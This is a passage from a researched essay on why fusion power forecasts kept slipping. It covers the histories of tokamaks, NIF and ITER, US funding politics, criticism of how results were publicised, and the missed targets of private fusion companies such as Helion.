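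Wurzel and Hsu find the same pattern in other types of fusion machine. Performance improves quickly at first, then more slowly as it nears the level needed for breakeven. They say people commonly blame the cost of the facilities, and cite $3.5 billion for NIF and more than $25 billion for ITER. They also think cheaper designs might avoid the slowdown, because newcomers can use the plasma theory and computer models that the older programmes paid for. Most of these designs have not come near breakeven yet, so physical difficulties may also contribute to the slowdown.

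### Plasmas that leaked

Tokamaks have to be so large because hot plasma escapes from magnetic fields much faster than the pioneers expected. Lyman Spitzer, who started fusion research at Princeton in 1951, planned three machines of increasing size and expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible. If it was, the largest machine, Model C, would reach 100 million degrees within a decade and in effect be a prototype power reactor.

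Spitzer's theory treated the plasma as independent particles that would follow the magnetic field lines smoothly. The plasma physicist Harold Furth later said of the machines of this period that "they turned them on and they didn't work worth a damn". According to IFP, Model A reached only about half the temperature Spitzer had predicted, and its plasma dissipated far too quickly. Model B reached its target of a million degrees but also lost its plasma too quickly. The plasma was churning, and researchers found that it escaped faster as it got hotter. Model C never got beyond about a million degrees, and it held its plasma for a thousandth of a second.

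Researchers could not reliably measure what was happening inside their machines. The British team withdrew Cockcroft's claim about ZETA within months of his January 1958 announcement (IFP dates it to 1957). The signals they had taken as evidence of fusion temperatures came from a few high-energy particles, while most of the plasma was far cooler. Wurzel and Hsu explain that instabilities in early machines of ZETA's type accelerated particles to such energies, and that the resulting fusion reactions could never have been scaled up to breakeven.

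By one estimate, ZETA's triple product was about 500,000 times too low for breakeven, even in an ideal plasma. To meet Cockcroft and Thonemann's date of 1968, it would have had to double about every six months for a decade, much faster than tokamaks managed even in their best years. Lawson's criterion had been public since 1957, but nobody knew how badly the plasma leaked.

The Soviet tokamaks looked much better in 1968, when their builders reported temperatures of ten million degrees. Western scientists suspected another false signal until a British team took a new laser thermometer to Moscow and confirmed the result in 1969. The rush of construction that followed produced the steep part of the curve. But IFP stresses that nobody really knew why tokamaks worked. Engineers relied on scaling laws, rules fitted to measurements from existing machines, and some of the largest improvements were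 accidents. A German team discovered a better mode of confinement in 1982, and in 1986 the TFTR team doubled their confinement time after an unusually thorough cleaning of the vessel.

The designers of TFTR and JET aimed for breakeven, but neither machine reached it. In the 1990s, the teams running JET and its Japanese counterpart, JT-60U, reported Q values of 1.14 and 1.2, but these were estimates of what the machines would have achieved with tritium in the fuel. JET's 0.64 is still the highest Q that any tokamak has reached with tritium.

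JET's later records show how a field can truthfully report progress without getting closer to its goal. JET produced 59 megajoules of fusion energy in a single shot in 2021 and 69 megajoules, about the energy in two litres of petrol, in 2023. Each was a record for any fusion experiment. But Q, the ratio of energy out to energy in, was 0.33 and 0.37 for those shots, little more than half the 1997 record. This was not a failure, because the team was practising long pulses for ITER and was not trying to raise Q. Still, a reader who saw only the headlines about a new energy record could easily have missed that Q had fallen.

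### A late success with lasers

The laser facility NIF passed breakeven ten years after its target. Livermore originally planned to finish the building in 2002 for $2.1 billion but finished it in 2009 for about $4 billion, according to IFP. The laboratory then aimed for ignition by 2012 and missed that deadline. In 2011 Steve Koonin, the senior science official at the US Department of Energy, had said that ignition was "proving more elusive than hoped" and that it might require a scientific discovery.

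In August 2021 a shot returned about 70% of the laser energy. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15, according to Slashdot's *Since 2022 Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough* (2025). That is a Q of 1.5. By May 2024 the laboratory had reported four more successful shots, with Q as high as about 2.4. The best shot in Wurzel and Hsu's update took place in April 2025 and reached a Q of 4.13.

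The gain stayed below 1 for twelve years and then increased sixfold in less than four, as we would expect from the physics of laser fusion. Less than 1% of the laser energy heats the centre of the fuel, so laser fusion can break even only if the centre ignites and the burn spreads into the colder fuel around it. Improving the implosion adds little output until this happens, after which even small improvements can raise the output greatly.

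The triple product is a poor guide to this leap at NIF. It falls in the best shots because burning fuel blows itself apart sooner. Wurzel and Hsu stop plotting NIF's triple product after August 2021 and switch to Q, but the leap would have been hard to predict from earlier values of Q too.

These results are still far short of what a power plant needs. The lasers used about 300 megajoules of electricity for the 2022 shot, and the fusion energy was about 1% of that. If the April 2025 shot used the same amount of electricity, the figure was about 3%. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a practical laser plant needs a Q of about 100 or more, and a magnetic one about 20 or more.

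### ITER's moving dates

ITER grew out of an international design study that began in 1979, and it took its present name in 1986 after Mikhail Gorbachev promoted it as a way to ease Cold War tensions. The 1997 design was for a $10 billion reactor producing 1,500 megawatts of fusion power. Japan asked for a three-year delay and the United States left the project in 1998. The remaining partners approved a smaller machine that was expected to cost $5 billion and produce 500 megawatts, with a target Q of 10 but no ignition. The United States returned in 2003, and construction began in 2006.

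| Plan made in | Start of operation | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2008 | 11 |
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 |

In each of these plans, ITER was about ten years away. From 2006 to 2024, the starting date slipped by 18 years, a slip rate of exactly 1. Unlike the figures Takeda and colleagues collected from many writers, these dates come from one project revising its own schedule, so a change of forecasters cannot explain the slip.

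Part of ITER's last delay came from faulty components. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, a Turkish newspaper report, describes a leak that engineers found in late 2021 in the thermal shield, which insulates the reactor's very cold magnets. Stress from bending and welding, together with chlorine left over from silver plating, had cracked the cooling pipes. ITER decided to replace the pipes and had to lift a section weighing over a thousand tonnes back out of the pit. The newspaper puts the extra cost of the delay at about €5 billion.

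The later milestones have moved less than the start of operation. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire : les startups privées sont-elles en train de doubler ITER ?* reports that the date for running the magnets at full energy moved from 2033 to 2036. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*, a Ukrainian report that draws on ITER's newsletter, gives 2039 for the first experiments with deuterium and tritium, four years later than in the 2016 plan, which is a slip rate of 0.5. The nine-year slip in the starting date therefore partly reflects a change in the order of the work. Only the experiments with tritium can show whether ITER reaches a Q of 10, so 2039 is the date that matters most for fusion power.

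ITER has kept to its new schedule since 2024. In November 2025 it reported that it was somewhat ahead of schedule and had spent less than expected (ITER, 2025), and in June 2026 it reported continued strong progress (ITER, 2026). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) shows the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections being installed in July, almost six months early. Europe completed its last section of the vacuum vessel, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026), and the section reached the site by early October.

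Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that workers installed the seventh of the core's nine sections on 25 and 26 November. The last two should follow by the middle of 2027, about half a year earlier than planned. Crews then have to weld the vessel together and fit the components inside it. Two good years are encouraging, but the project is ahead of a plan that had just added nine years to the schedule.

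### Fuel and walls

A power plant that matched ITER's projected triple product would still need to breed its tritium and have walls that last. Wurzel and Hsu list both among the necessary conditions for commercial fusion, and neither affects the triple product.

Each fusion reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts, so the amount of tritium a machine burns can be calculated from its energy output. JET's record shot of 69 megajoules burned about a tenth of a milligram. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion heat for a year would burn about 56 kilograms. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so a stockpile shrinks by more than 5% a year even if nobody uses it. An experiment can run on tritium from outside, but a fleet of power plants would depend on breeding their own, which nobody has yet demonstrated at that scale.

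Reactor walls pose a similar problem. According to IFP, neutrons gradually degrade the inside of a reactor and make it radioactive. Engineers can test small samples in other ways, but a full test of a wall or breeding blanket needs a machine that produces neutrons at roughly the rate of a power plant for months at a time, and no such machine exists. The delays in plasma physics have therefore delayed the engineering too. Forecasters who expected commercial power soon after breakeven assumed, with almost no experience to support them, that this later work would go smoothly.

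### Did the money never come?

Fusion researchers' well-known reply to complaints about missed dates is that governments never paid for the programme those dates depended on. In the United States, they can point to the *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976) from ERDA, then the federal agency in charge of energy research. The plan estimated that a demonstration reactor could start operating between 1993 and 2005, depending on progress and early funding, and that reaching that point would cost about $15 billion from 1978 onward, in 1978 dollars.

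The planners described several levels of funding, called Logics. Each serious path began with TFTR, followed by a reactor to test ignition, an experimental power reactor and then the demonstration plant. Logic III, the reference case, scheduled the demonstration plant for 1998. IFP gives 2005 for the slower Logic II and 1990 for Logic V, the most aggressive, although 1990 lies outside the range in the plan's own summary. Another path kept funding at its existing level, with general research and no schedule for the large machines. Fusion supporters still circulate a chart of these paths and often call this one "fusion never".

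These forecasts were conditional, and Congress turned one into a goal without meeting its condition. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* traces the 1980 law, which set a target of a demonstration plant around 2000, to the 1976 plan and notes that the government never carried out the law's provisions. Funding for fusion research rose from just under $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977, peaked at $468.5 million in 1984, and then declined. According to IFP, funding since that peak has stayed below the "fusion never" line.

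The peak budget was also smaller than it looks. The plan's reference case required $15 billion from 1978 to 1998, an average of about $700 million a year. US prices rose by roughly 60% between 1978 and 1984, so if the budget figures are not adjusted for inflation, the programme's best year was worth about $300 million in the plan's dollars, less than half the required average.

The cancellations fit this explanation. The US government mothballed a large magnetic machine at Livermore the day after construction finished, without ever running an experiment on it. In 1990 it cancelled a tokamak designed to reach ignition, in 1991 a cheaper alternative, and in 1996 a still smaller one. The United States built only one of the plan's four machines, TFTR. The missed target of 2000 is therefore very weak evidence about whether the plan would have worked. The triple product also stopped rising at about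 the time governments stopped building larger tokamaks, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

### Late projects that had money

Underfunding is a much weaker explanation for the failures of projects that governments did pay for. Spitzer's machines failed because his theory was wrong, while the American fusion budget was rising from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958. TFTR, the only step of the 1976 plan that received its planned funding, reached about a quarter of the breakeven it was designed for. Budgets for laser fusion nearly tripled between 1995 and 1999, to $508 million, but NIF still opened seven years late and achieved ignition ten years after its target date. ITER's official cost has risen from $5 billion to $22 billion, and the cracks in its cooling pipes were not caused by a lack of money.

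Extra money might also have gone into the wrong machine. Robert Hirsch, who led the American push for large tokamaks in the 1970s, concluded in 1985 that the tokamak was probably impractical as a power plant because its shape was too complicated. If he was right, a fully funded programme could have delivered a demonstration plant on time, but one that no electricity company wanted to copy.

Funding is also hard to treat as a separate cause, because slow progress was one of the reasons governments lost interest, along with falling oil prices. A date that holds only if a government doubles its spending is of limited use to anyone who has to guess whether it will. Readers who planned around the year 2000 needed an estimate of the budget as well as the physics.

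ITER gives a rough idea of how late a fully funded American programme might have been. In 2006 its planners allowed ten years until operation, and the current schedule implies 28. If the 22 years from the 1976 plan to its reference date of 1998 had stretched in the same proportion, the demonstration plant would have opened in about 2038. That is probably too pessimistic, since ITER's partners build parts in different countries and have to agree on every major change. With half the overrun, the plant would have opened in about 2018. On that guess, full funding would have put fusion power on the grid roughly twenty years later than planned, and roughly twenty years before the pilot plant that the National Academies now hope for.

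## How did fusion research keep its funding and credibility?

Missed dates cost fusion researchers money. In the United States, Congress cut the magnetic fusion budget by a third in a single year and later took the country out of ITER, but it never closed the programme. In *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a Congressional Research Service history, Rowberg (2000) counts $15.8 billion in appropriations between 1951 and 2000, at 2000 prices. Even in 1999, when its funding was the lowest since 1974, the programme received nearly twice as much in real terms as it had in the late 1960s.

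### The act of 1980

Political support for fusion in the United States peaked around October 1980, when President Carter signed a law that set a target date of about 2000 for a demonstration plant. According to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980), Representative Mike McCormack first introduced a more ambitious bill that would have required a large engineering test facility by 1987. The Department of Energy called that unrealistic. The compromise set a 1990 date for a more modest engineering device, and Congress passed it with strong support from both parties.

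In the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, the US Congress declared that money, rather than technical barriers, was limiting progress. It said a faster programme would need budget increases of 25% in both 1982 and 1983, and a doubling within seven years, not counting inflation. The act did not require the demonstration plant to compete on price with other sources of energy. But it authorised money only for 1981, and left even that to the usual annual bill. Physics Today warned that funding after 1981 would depend largely on the next Congress.

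Funding fell short almost at once because the new president, Ronald Reagan, wanted to balance the budget. Congress's auditors reported in *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (GAO, 1983) that the 1983 budget of $466 million was 24% below the level the act envisioned. The Department of Energy had already dropped the engineering device and the demonstration plant, and planned to build a single intermediate reactor and leave the rest to industry. Industry representatives said the costs and risks would keep companies from committing large sums until somebody had built a commercial prototype.

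The department had also halted work on a facility for testing reactor materials under heavy neutron bombardment. Its head of energy research estimated that the smaller machine still available would need 500 to 2,000 years to collect the same data.

The U.S. Code (2024) still commits the country to operating a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century", because Congress never repealed that goal.

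### When a missed date brought more money

Members of Congress noticed that the dates were slipping, but in the 1970s they usually responded by voting for more money. The table is based on the committee reports that Rowberg collected, in which "feasibility" means roughly breakeven.

| Year | Estimate before Congress | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–68 | Feasibility in 10 or 11 years | Endorsed the date, then withdrew support for doubling the budget |
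| 1971–72 | Feasibility possible by 1980, with adequate funding | Gave more than the administration requested |
| 1974 | Demonstration reactor in the late 1990s, not the mid-1990s | Authorised more money and ordered faster work |
| 1976 | Demonstration reactor between 2005 and 2010 | Called the slip "unacceptable" and authorised more money |
| 1984 | Practical fusion 40 to 50 years away | Gave less than the administration requested and asked for more basic science |
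| 1989 | Commercial date still receding | Named no further target dates |

Congress gave the fusion programme about $23 million more than the administration requested for 1977, the year after the committee called the slip unacceptable, but $43 million less than requested for 1985.

Oil prices explain much of the difference. When energy was scarce, delays in developing a fusion power plant were a reason to speed up the work, even though nobody expected fusion to relieve the immediate shortage. By the mid-1980s oil was getting cheaper and the urgency had gone. Rowberg thinks the new estimates also hurt fusion, because 40 or 50 more years at the existing level of effort would have cost a great deal.

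Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, argued in the 1990s that a technological promise becomes an obligation once funders accept it. The researchers have to try to deliver, and the funders have to give them the money and time to do so. That usually means a protected budget, so the researchers don't have to defend their work every year against other uses of the money. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), a review of the field by Mads Borup, van Lente and two colleagues, stressed that expectations help to shape the future they describe, because people commit money and careers because of them.

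The committee's reaction in 1976 fits this account well. Its members had accepted a date and authorised TFTR, the big Princeton tokamak, so they treated the delay as a failure to meet an obligation rather than as evidence against the promise. The theory explains less well how much money a promise attracts. According to Rowberg, Congress described fusion's benefits in almost the same way from the early 1960s to the early 1980s. But the budget rose more than sixfold in real terms between 1967 and 1977, then fell by about 40% over the next ten years.

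### From energy programme to plasma science

The worst cut came in the 1996 budget, when funding fell from $357.2 million to $244.1 million, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee Meets* (1996). Rowberg calls this a 40% cut from the Department of Energy's request, but his own table shows a cut of about a third. Robert Conn, who chaired the department's fusion advisory committee, called the budget "a de facto decision to end U.S. leadership".

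The Department of Energy (1996) attributed the cut to enormous pressure on Congress to reduce spending and the lack of a clear, immediate need driving the schedule for fusion. The programme had presented itself as an energy project with milestones that required rapidly rising budgets, so it was badly placed when budgets stopped rising.

Congress told the department to restructure the programme and expect roughly level funding for several years. The advisory committee responded with a new mission, to advance plasma science, fusion science and fusion technology. AIP described the change as a move away from a "schedule-driven" energy technology programme. The new plan had no target date for a demonstration plant. The programme's name changed from Magnetic Fusion Energy to Fusion Energy Sciences, and by 1998 Congress had moved its budget from the energy supply account to the science account.

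Officials then judged the programme by the quality of its science. In 1999 Michael Holland, the White House budget examiner for fusion, told Fusion Power Associates, a group that promotes fusion, that he saw fusion as "a science program and not an energy technology program". He said he would judge it mainly on scientific excellence, as he judged particle physics. Stephen Dean, who wrote the 1976 plan and later headed the group, quotes him in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. In 2001 a National Research Council panel found the quality of the science "easily on a par" with other leading areas of physical science. The programme succeeded by that standard, although it was no closer to having a date for a power plant.

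In 1964, when progress towards a reactor was slow, the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy had already said that the new knowledge of plasmas justified the investment.

But the White House budget office first used the change to propose removing all the remaining engineering work, and Dean wrote in 2004 that the surviving engineering programme was "a skeleton of what it once was". The House Appropriations Committee endorsed the new goals for 1997 but cut their funding, and said the work would go somewhat more slowly. Rowberg doubted that Congress would ever have spent so much on plasma physics for its own sake. The programme therefore still needed the promise of energy to justify its size, even though it was doing less of the engineering that a power plant required. Rowberg thought this was unstable, because researchers would eventually have to ask for larger machines and face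 the old questions again.

### Promises that were hard to check

Researchers still named dates, but they often attached a budget to them. In 1990 a government advisory panel recommended 2025 as the target for a demonstration plant. Dean explains that the panel assumed a new tokamak to test ignition and a budget that would almost double to $620 million by 1996. The government cancelled the tokamak, and the 1996 budget was less than half what the panel had assumed. In 1998 leaders of the laser programme proposed a $2 billion test facility, with a decision on a demonstration plant to follow around 2023. The money for that schedule did not come either.

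These conditions were reasonable, since building a reactor takes money and the auditors confirmed in 1983 that the money had not been provided. They also made the forecasts almost impossible to refute, because a forecaster never has to withdraw a date that assumes a budget no government has been willing to provide. Dean wrote in 2004 that a demonstration plant could still be running in far less than fifty years if the government committed to engineering, though he admitted that such a commitment was unlikely.

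Distant dates were also safe for politicians. When President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin ITER, he said the project would advance the effort to produce commercial fusion energy "by the middle of this century", according to Physics Today's *US Plans to Rejoin ITER Collaboration* (2003). He would have to leave office about forty years before anyone could check that date. There is no sign that he or his advisers chose it for that reason. Takeda and colleagues found that published forecasts from those years also put commercial fusion about fifty years away.

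A distant date can also weaken support. The estimate of 40 to 50 years helped turn Congress against the energy programme in the 1980s, and a nearer date might have kept its interest longer. In April 2022 the White House chose a nearer date when it announced a "bold decadal vision" for commercial fusion, but that date still fell after any second term President Biden could have served.

Officials could point to progress in physics measurements before they had a working reactor. Rowberg reproduces a chart from the Princeton laboratory in which the fusion power of tokamaks rises almost a trillionfold in thirty years. A White House energy policy group reported in 2001 that experiments had gone from producing a tenth of a watt for a hundredth of a second to producing more than ten million watts for about a second, which it described as ten billion times more energy. These impressive increases depend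 heavily on the starting point, because the first machines produced almost no fusion. Rowberg adds that Q, the ratio of fusion power to the heating power supplied, had reached only about 0.6, and that a working reactor would need more than 10.

### Leaving ITER and rejoining it

In 1998 the United States could leave ITER fairly cheaply because it had only agreed to help design the reactor. VOA reports that Congress considered the $10 billion design too expensive. According to Rowberg, House appropriators also questioned whether the tokamak was the most promising technology and whether the other partners would meet their commitments. AIP reported that Energy Secretary Bill Richardson signed a one-year extension of American participation in September. Congress then provided just enough money to close out the American share of the work.

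The remaining ITER partners halved the project's cost and carried on. By November 2001 they were negotiating over construction, and leaders of the House Science Committee feared that the United States would be left behind. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham agreed to review the project again but said he would move carefully, since joining "could imply commitment beyond this Administration". A National Research Council panel recommended negotiating to rejoin, according to Physics Today's *Rejoin ITER* (2003), and Bush approved the recommendation.

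In a 2005 statement published by AIP, Sherwood Boehlert, chairman of the House Science Committee, still threatened to do everything in his power to kill ITER unless the fusion community agreed by March to shrink its domestic programme to pay for it. He said he would not let the country enter "an international commitment that it cannot afford". Like Abraham, he expected the agreement to bind later governments, and he wanted to settle the cost before anyone signed.

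Seven partners signed the ITER agreement in November 2006. None could withdraw for the first ten years, and a partner that left later would still owe its share of the construction costs. The European Union, as host, could not withdraw at all.

In 2017, the Trump administration proposed paying $63 million towards ITER. Power Magazine's *Fusion Power* quotes an ITER official who said this amounted, for all practical purposes, to withdrawal. In March 2018 Congress provided $122 million instead, according to Digital Journal. The ITER agreement had not stopped the administration from trying to pay less than the project needed. It may have influenced Congress, but the same spending bill also rescued many other scientific projects that the president wanted to cut. The clearer difference from 1998 is that leaving would now have meant breaking a signed commitment and abandoning a reactor already under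 construction.

### Laser fusion and the weapons budget

Laser fusion had more dependable funding. When Congress created the Department of Energy in the late 1970s, it put this research in the nuclear weapons account. A laser shot reproduces some of the conditions inside a hydrogen bomb on a tiny scale, so the results are useful to weapons scientists even if nobody ever builds a laser power plant. In the early 1980s the House occasionally tried to fund a little civilian laser research from the magnetic fusion budget, but the Senate refused. Congress did not provide such funds again until 1991.

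The separation helped in the 1990s. Congress cut funding for magnetic fusion while paying for NIF, the giant laser at Livermore, as part of a programme to maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions. Dean, who wanted more money for both approaches, wrote that laser fusion had done considerably better and that its budget was at a high point in 2004.

NIF also survived missing its 2012 deadline for ignition. In May 2016 the Department of Energy reported that the question was "if", not when, the laser could reach ignition in its existing form. Power Magazine, citing an article in Science, explains that the department had stuck with NIF through delays and cost overruns partly because it argued that the experiments would provide vital results for the scientists who maintain the weapons stockpile. NIF achieved ignition in 2022. Officials might well have closed it before then if they had judged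 it only as a step towards a power plant.

This is good evidence that patience can produce results in fusion research, but weaker evidence that the promise of energy can keep funders patient, because the people who paid for the machine had another use for it.

### New reasons for an old promise

The public case for fusion has also changed as energy concerns have changed. Fumento points out that reliance on fossil fuels, the safety of nuclear plants and global warming became reasons for fusion only decades after the research began. In 1980 Congress cited an impending worldwide shortage of conventional fuels. Two years later a House committee valued fusion fuel because no foreign government could embargo it. By 2001 the White House energy group was praising fusion for having no emissions or meltdown risk, and suggested it could supply a hydrogen economy. Hydrogen has since faded from the case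 for fusion, which now includes the electricity demand of AI data centres.

A plentiful source of clean energy would help with all of these problems, and the features that made fusion attractive in 1980 were still there in 2001. In that respect, it would be unfair to conclude, as a cynic might, that researchers decided on the machine first and looked for a problem afterwards.

A stronger objection is that each reason for funding fusion came from a problem politicians wanted to solve soon, while fusion was always decades away. The oil crisis had ended long before any plant in the 1976 plan could have opened. The same objection applies to climate change if other clean sources are available sooner. A reader commenting on an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argued that fusion would have to cut at least as much carbon per dollar and per year as renewables and efficiency do, and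 that spending on slower, costlier options makes climate change worse.

### Were the gains misdescribed?

Some critics argue that fusion researchers kept their funding partly by making their results sound better than they were. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Victor Gilinsky, a physicist and former nuclear regulator, criticises the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, for presenting NIF's ignition in 2022 as a significant step towards "zero carbon abundant energy" without counting the far larger amount of energy the lasers used.

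A comment below the article is signed "DL Jas.", evidently Daniel Jassby, a retired Princeton fusion physicist and one of the field's best-known critics. He accuses the heads of the fusion laboratories of humouring and even misleading government agencies for seventy years "to keep the dollars flowing". He says "fusion fever" has risen and fallen repeatedly, and he expects the current outbreak to fade by 2030.

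Jassby thinks NIF's ignition was fusion's equivalent of Fermi's first fission reactor, contrary to Gilinsky's claim that fusion has none. But he complains that nobody has the technology to turn it into a power plant, not even a practical laser, and he expects the necessary inventions to take half a century. He is harsher about magnetic fusion, which he says is stagnating and far from scientific feasibility.

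Another commenter, evidently the journalist Steven Krivit, gives a more detailed account of how the confusion spread. Promoters of JET, the European tokamak, said 24 megawatts went in and 16 came out. The 24 megawatts were only the heating power that reached the plasma, and Krivit says the machine needed about 700 megawatts of electricity to run. Many people, including two of ITER's own spokesmen according to Krivit, then assumed ITER would turn 50 megawatts into 500.

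Krivit estimates that ITER will need between 300 and 440 megawatts of electricity. ITER will have no turbine, but if one converted 40% of its 500 megawatts of heat, it would produce 200 megawatts of electricity, less than even his lower estimate of what ITER will need. Krivit says that most fusion organisations corrected their public statements after he contacted them, so although the errors had lasted for years, few people defended them once challenged.

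Even Dean, a careful historian in most respects, wrote that TFTR, JET and Japan's JT-60 had all reached conditions "approximating" breakeven, although TFTR's best Q was 0.27. Fumento found that TFTR's website described its record power as enough for more than 3,000 homes without mentioning the energy needed to produce it.

Power Magazine suggests that researchers time their breakthroughs for the budget season. Its evidence is a list of six headlines from the second half of 2017, when Congress was debating the budget almost continuously. One of them doesn't fit the claim, because it announced that fusion had slipped beyond 2050, and news of a delay would have been unlikely to help researchers get funding.

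Researchers can fairly reply that Q is the right measure for a physicist who wants to know how well the fuel burns, and that leaving out the electricity the machine uses is not deceptive if the speaker explains the definition. But that explanation matters most when speaking to politicians and investors, who want to know about power plants and could easily misunderstand a comparison with thousands of homes.

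Researchers can also point to independent reviews of the science. In 1999 an advisory task force for the energy secretary concluded that physicists "can and will" solve the problem of sustaining a fusion reaction with enough gain for a commercial plant. It gave no date, and said the timing would depend on funding, management, international cooperation and the scientists' creativity. A programme like this does have to be planned further ahead than an annual budget allows. But the task force's conclusion was about physics, and Rowberg expected the engineering that followed to be just as difficult.

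### Credible to whom?

Congress believed in fusion researchers enough to keep funding them, but never enough to build the demonstration plant it had asked for. AIP's *Congressional Hearing on Restructured Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (1996) describes a hearing at which the subcommittee's chairman, Dana Rohrabacher, attacked fusion as a "40-year, $14 billion" programme that ignored budget realities. The overall message was still support for continuing the restructured work. Early AI researchers had less protection. After James Lighthill's critical report of 1973, the British government cut most of its support for their field.

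Fusion's standing among other physicists rested on the quality of the plasma research, which they could check for themselves. They could admire that research without expecting it to lead to a useful power plant. The National Research Council panel that praised the science in 2001 did not examine the engineering. Robert Hirsch, who had led the American push for tokamaks, told the New York Times in 2012 that tokamaks faced "insurmountable barriers" as a source of power.

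Most people could not evaluate a plasma experiment, so they judged fusion by its predicted dates. The joke that fusion is always thirty years away spread even while physicists rated the science favourably. Public ridicule may not have hurt the programme much, because the committees that set its budget had stopped asking for a date by the end of the 1980s.

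## What do private fusion companies show about hype?

Private fusion companies started giving dates again, and their dates were much earlier than those in government plans. In 2012, Europe's official roadmap set a target of fusion electricity by 2050, while the Canadian company General Fusion was reportedly aiming for a working reactor by 2020. Many of the companies' dates have passed, so we can already check forecasts made only ten or fifteen years ago.

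### Promises and results

Jassby, the retired Princeton physicist who accused fusion laboratories of misleading governments, listed the companies' forecasts in a 2019 article and called the ventures "voodoo fusion". The American Physical Society published the article without peer review. Many of his entries come from headlines on Next Big Future, a website that repeats promoters' announcements, so the wording may not be the companies' own. The table combines entries from his list with later promises.

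| Company | Promise made in | Target | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAE Technologies | 2011 | Commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020 | Missed |
| General Fusion | 2012 | Working reactor by 2020 | Missed |
| Lockheed Martin | 2014 | Prototype power plant in five years, commercial use within ten | Missed both |
| Helion | 2014 | Net energy gain within three years | Missed |
| Helion | 2015 | 50-megawatt pilot plant by 2019 | Missed |
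| General Fusion | 2015 | Net gain in 2018, commercial reactor in 2023 | Missed both |
| TAE Technologies | 2017 | Commercial fusion by 2027 | Open, with no net gain so far |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | 2018 | Power on the grid in 15 years | Open, but its test machine has moved from 2025 to 2027 |
| Helion | 2018 | Breakeven in less than three years | Missed |
| Helion | 2021 | Net electricity in 2024 | Missed |
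| Helion | 2023 | Plant online by 2028, 50 megawatts a year later | Open, but Helion has weakened the wording |

The companies missed every target whose date has passed. Only NIF has exceeded scientific breakeven, and no fusion machine has produced net electricity.

Lockheed Martin's fusion forecasts show that a predicted date with a slip rate of zero can still be wrong. In 2014 the aerospace company expected commercial use within a decade, and in 2016 it was reportedly still aiming for 2024. The date did not slip between those two forecasts, but 2024 came without a power plant.

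TAE's forecast date slipped by about 1.8 years for each year that passed between 2011 and January 2017. The middle of its forecast range was 2017 or 2018 when it spoke in 2011, and by January 2017 it expected commercial fusion by 2027. Two years later its chief executive said it would "begin" commercialisation by 2023, but "begin" is too vague to show that the date had moved earlier. According to Jassby, TAE's machine was then producing about five thousandths of a watt of fusion power while consuming tens of megawatts. Wurzel and Hsu report that TAE has since heated electrons to about 12 million degrees, apparently a first for its type of plasma.

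General Fusion squeezes a magnetised plasma with a collapsing metal wall, which heats the plasma much as a bicycle pump heats air. The squeeze has to finish before the heat leaks out. In the best test of an earlier series, the company raised the plasma's density about 190-fold in roughly 140 millionths of a second. *Compressional heating above 1 keV on the LM26 magnetized target fusion machine* (Plant, October 2026) reported that the company's newer machine had heated electrons to nearly 14 million degrees and the fuel nuclei to about 5 million. The nuclei are the particles that fuse, and with the usual fuel they need to be nearly thirty times hotter.

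This is real progress, and the company has published the measurements. The design also has an advantage over tokamaks, since the collapsing liquid lithium wall in a power plant would double as the breeding blanket. But in 2015 General Fusion was reportedly promising net gain by 2018, and eight years after that target date its fuel is still far too cold.

Jassby complained in 2019 that most of these companies had apparently never produced a fusion reaction. TAE, General Fusion and Helion have now all reported neutrons or other signs of fusion. He also proposed a half-serious law that the less fusion a design has achieved, the sooner its promoters promise a power plant. The forecasts of 2018 fit it fairly well. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which was building on decades of successful tokamaks, forecast a power plant in fifteen years, while General Fusion had almost no results and expected a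 demonstration plant in about five. But a handful of companies is too few to establish a law, and Jassby chose the ones that overpromised most.

### Helion, always three years away

Helion, founded in 2013 and based near Seattle, has made the boldest promises. Its machine forms two rings of plasma, fires them at each other and squeezes the merged plasma with a rising magnetic field. Currents inside the plasma help hold it together in what physicists call a field-reversed configuration. As the plasma expands, it should push back against the field and drive a current through the surrounding coils, so Helion would not need a steam turbine. It plans to fuse deuterium with helium-3, a rare form of helium, instead of with tritium.

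Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, told the Wall Street Journal in 2014 that "if our physics holds" the company hoped to reach a net energy gain within three years, or by 2017. Whether the physics would hold was what investors needed to know. In October 2018 Helion reportedly expected breakeven in less than three years, and in late 2021 it said it would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. The target date therefore moved seven years, from 2017 to 2024, in the seven years between 2014 and 2021, a slip rate of 1. The goal also became more ambitious over that time, because net electricity is harder to achieve than breakeven.

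Helion raised $500 million in 2021, in a round led by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Power Technology reported that the money would pay for completing Polaris, the company's seventh prototype. Helion had said it would produce net electricity in 2024, but Polaris only began operating late that year. In *Nuclear fusion is the tech that could power AI*, Becker (2025) asked Kirtley why anyone should trust the next date more. Kirtley replied that "we're doing something that is incredibly complex that's never been done before". Becker remarks that this answer gives more reason to doubt the date than to believe it.

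The next date was in a 2023 contract in which Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from its first commercial plant, now called Orion. According to TRT World's *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*, the company expected the plant to be online by 2028 and to generate at least 50 megawatts after a one-year ramp-up.

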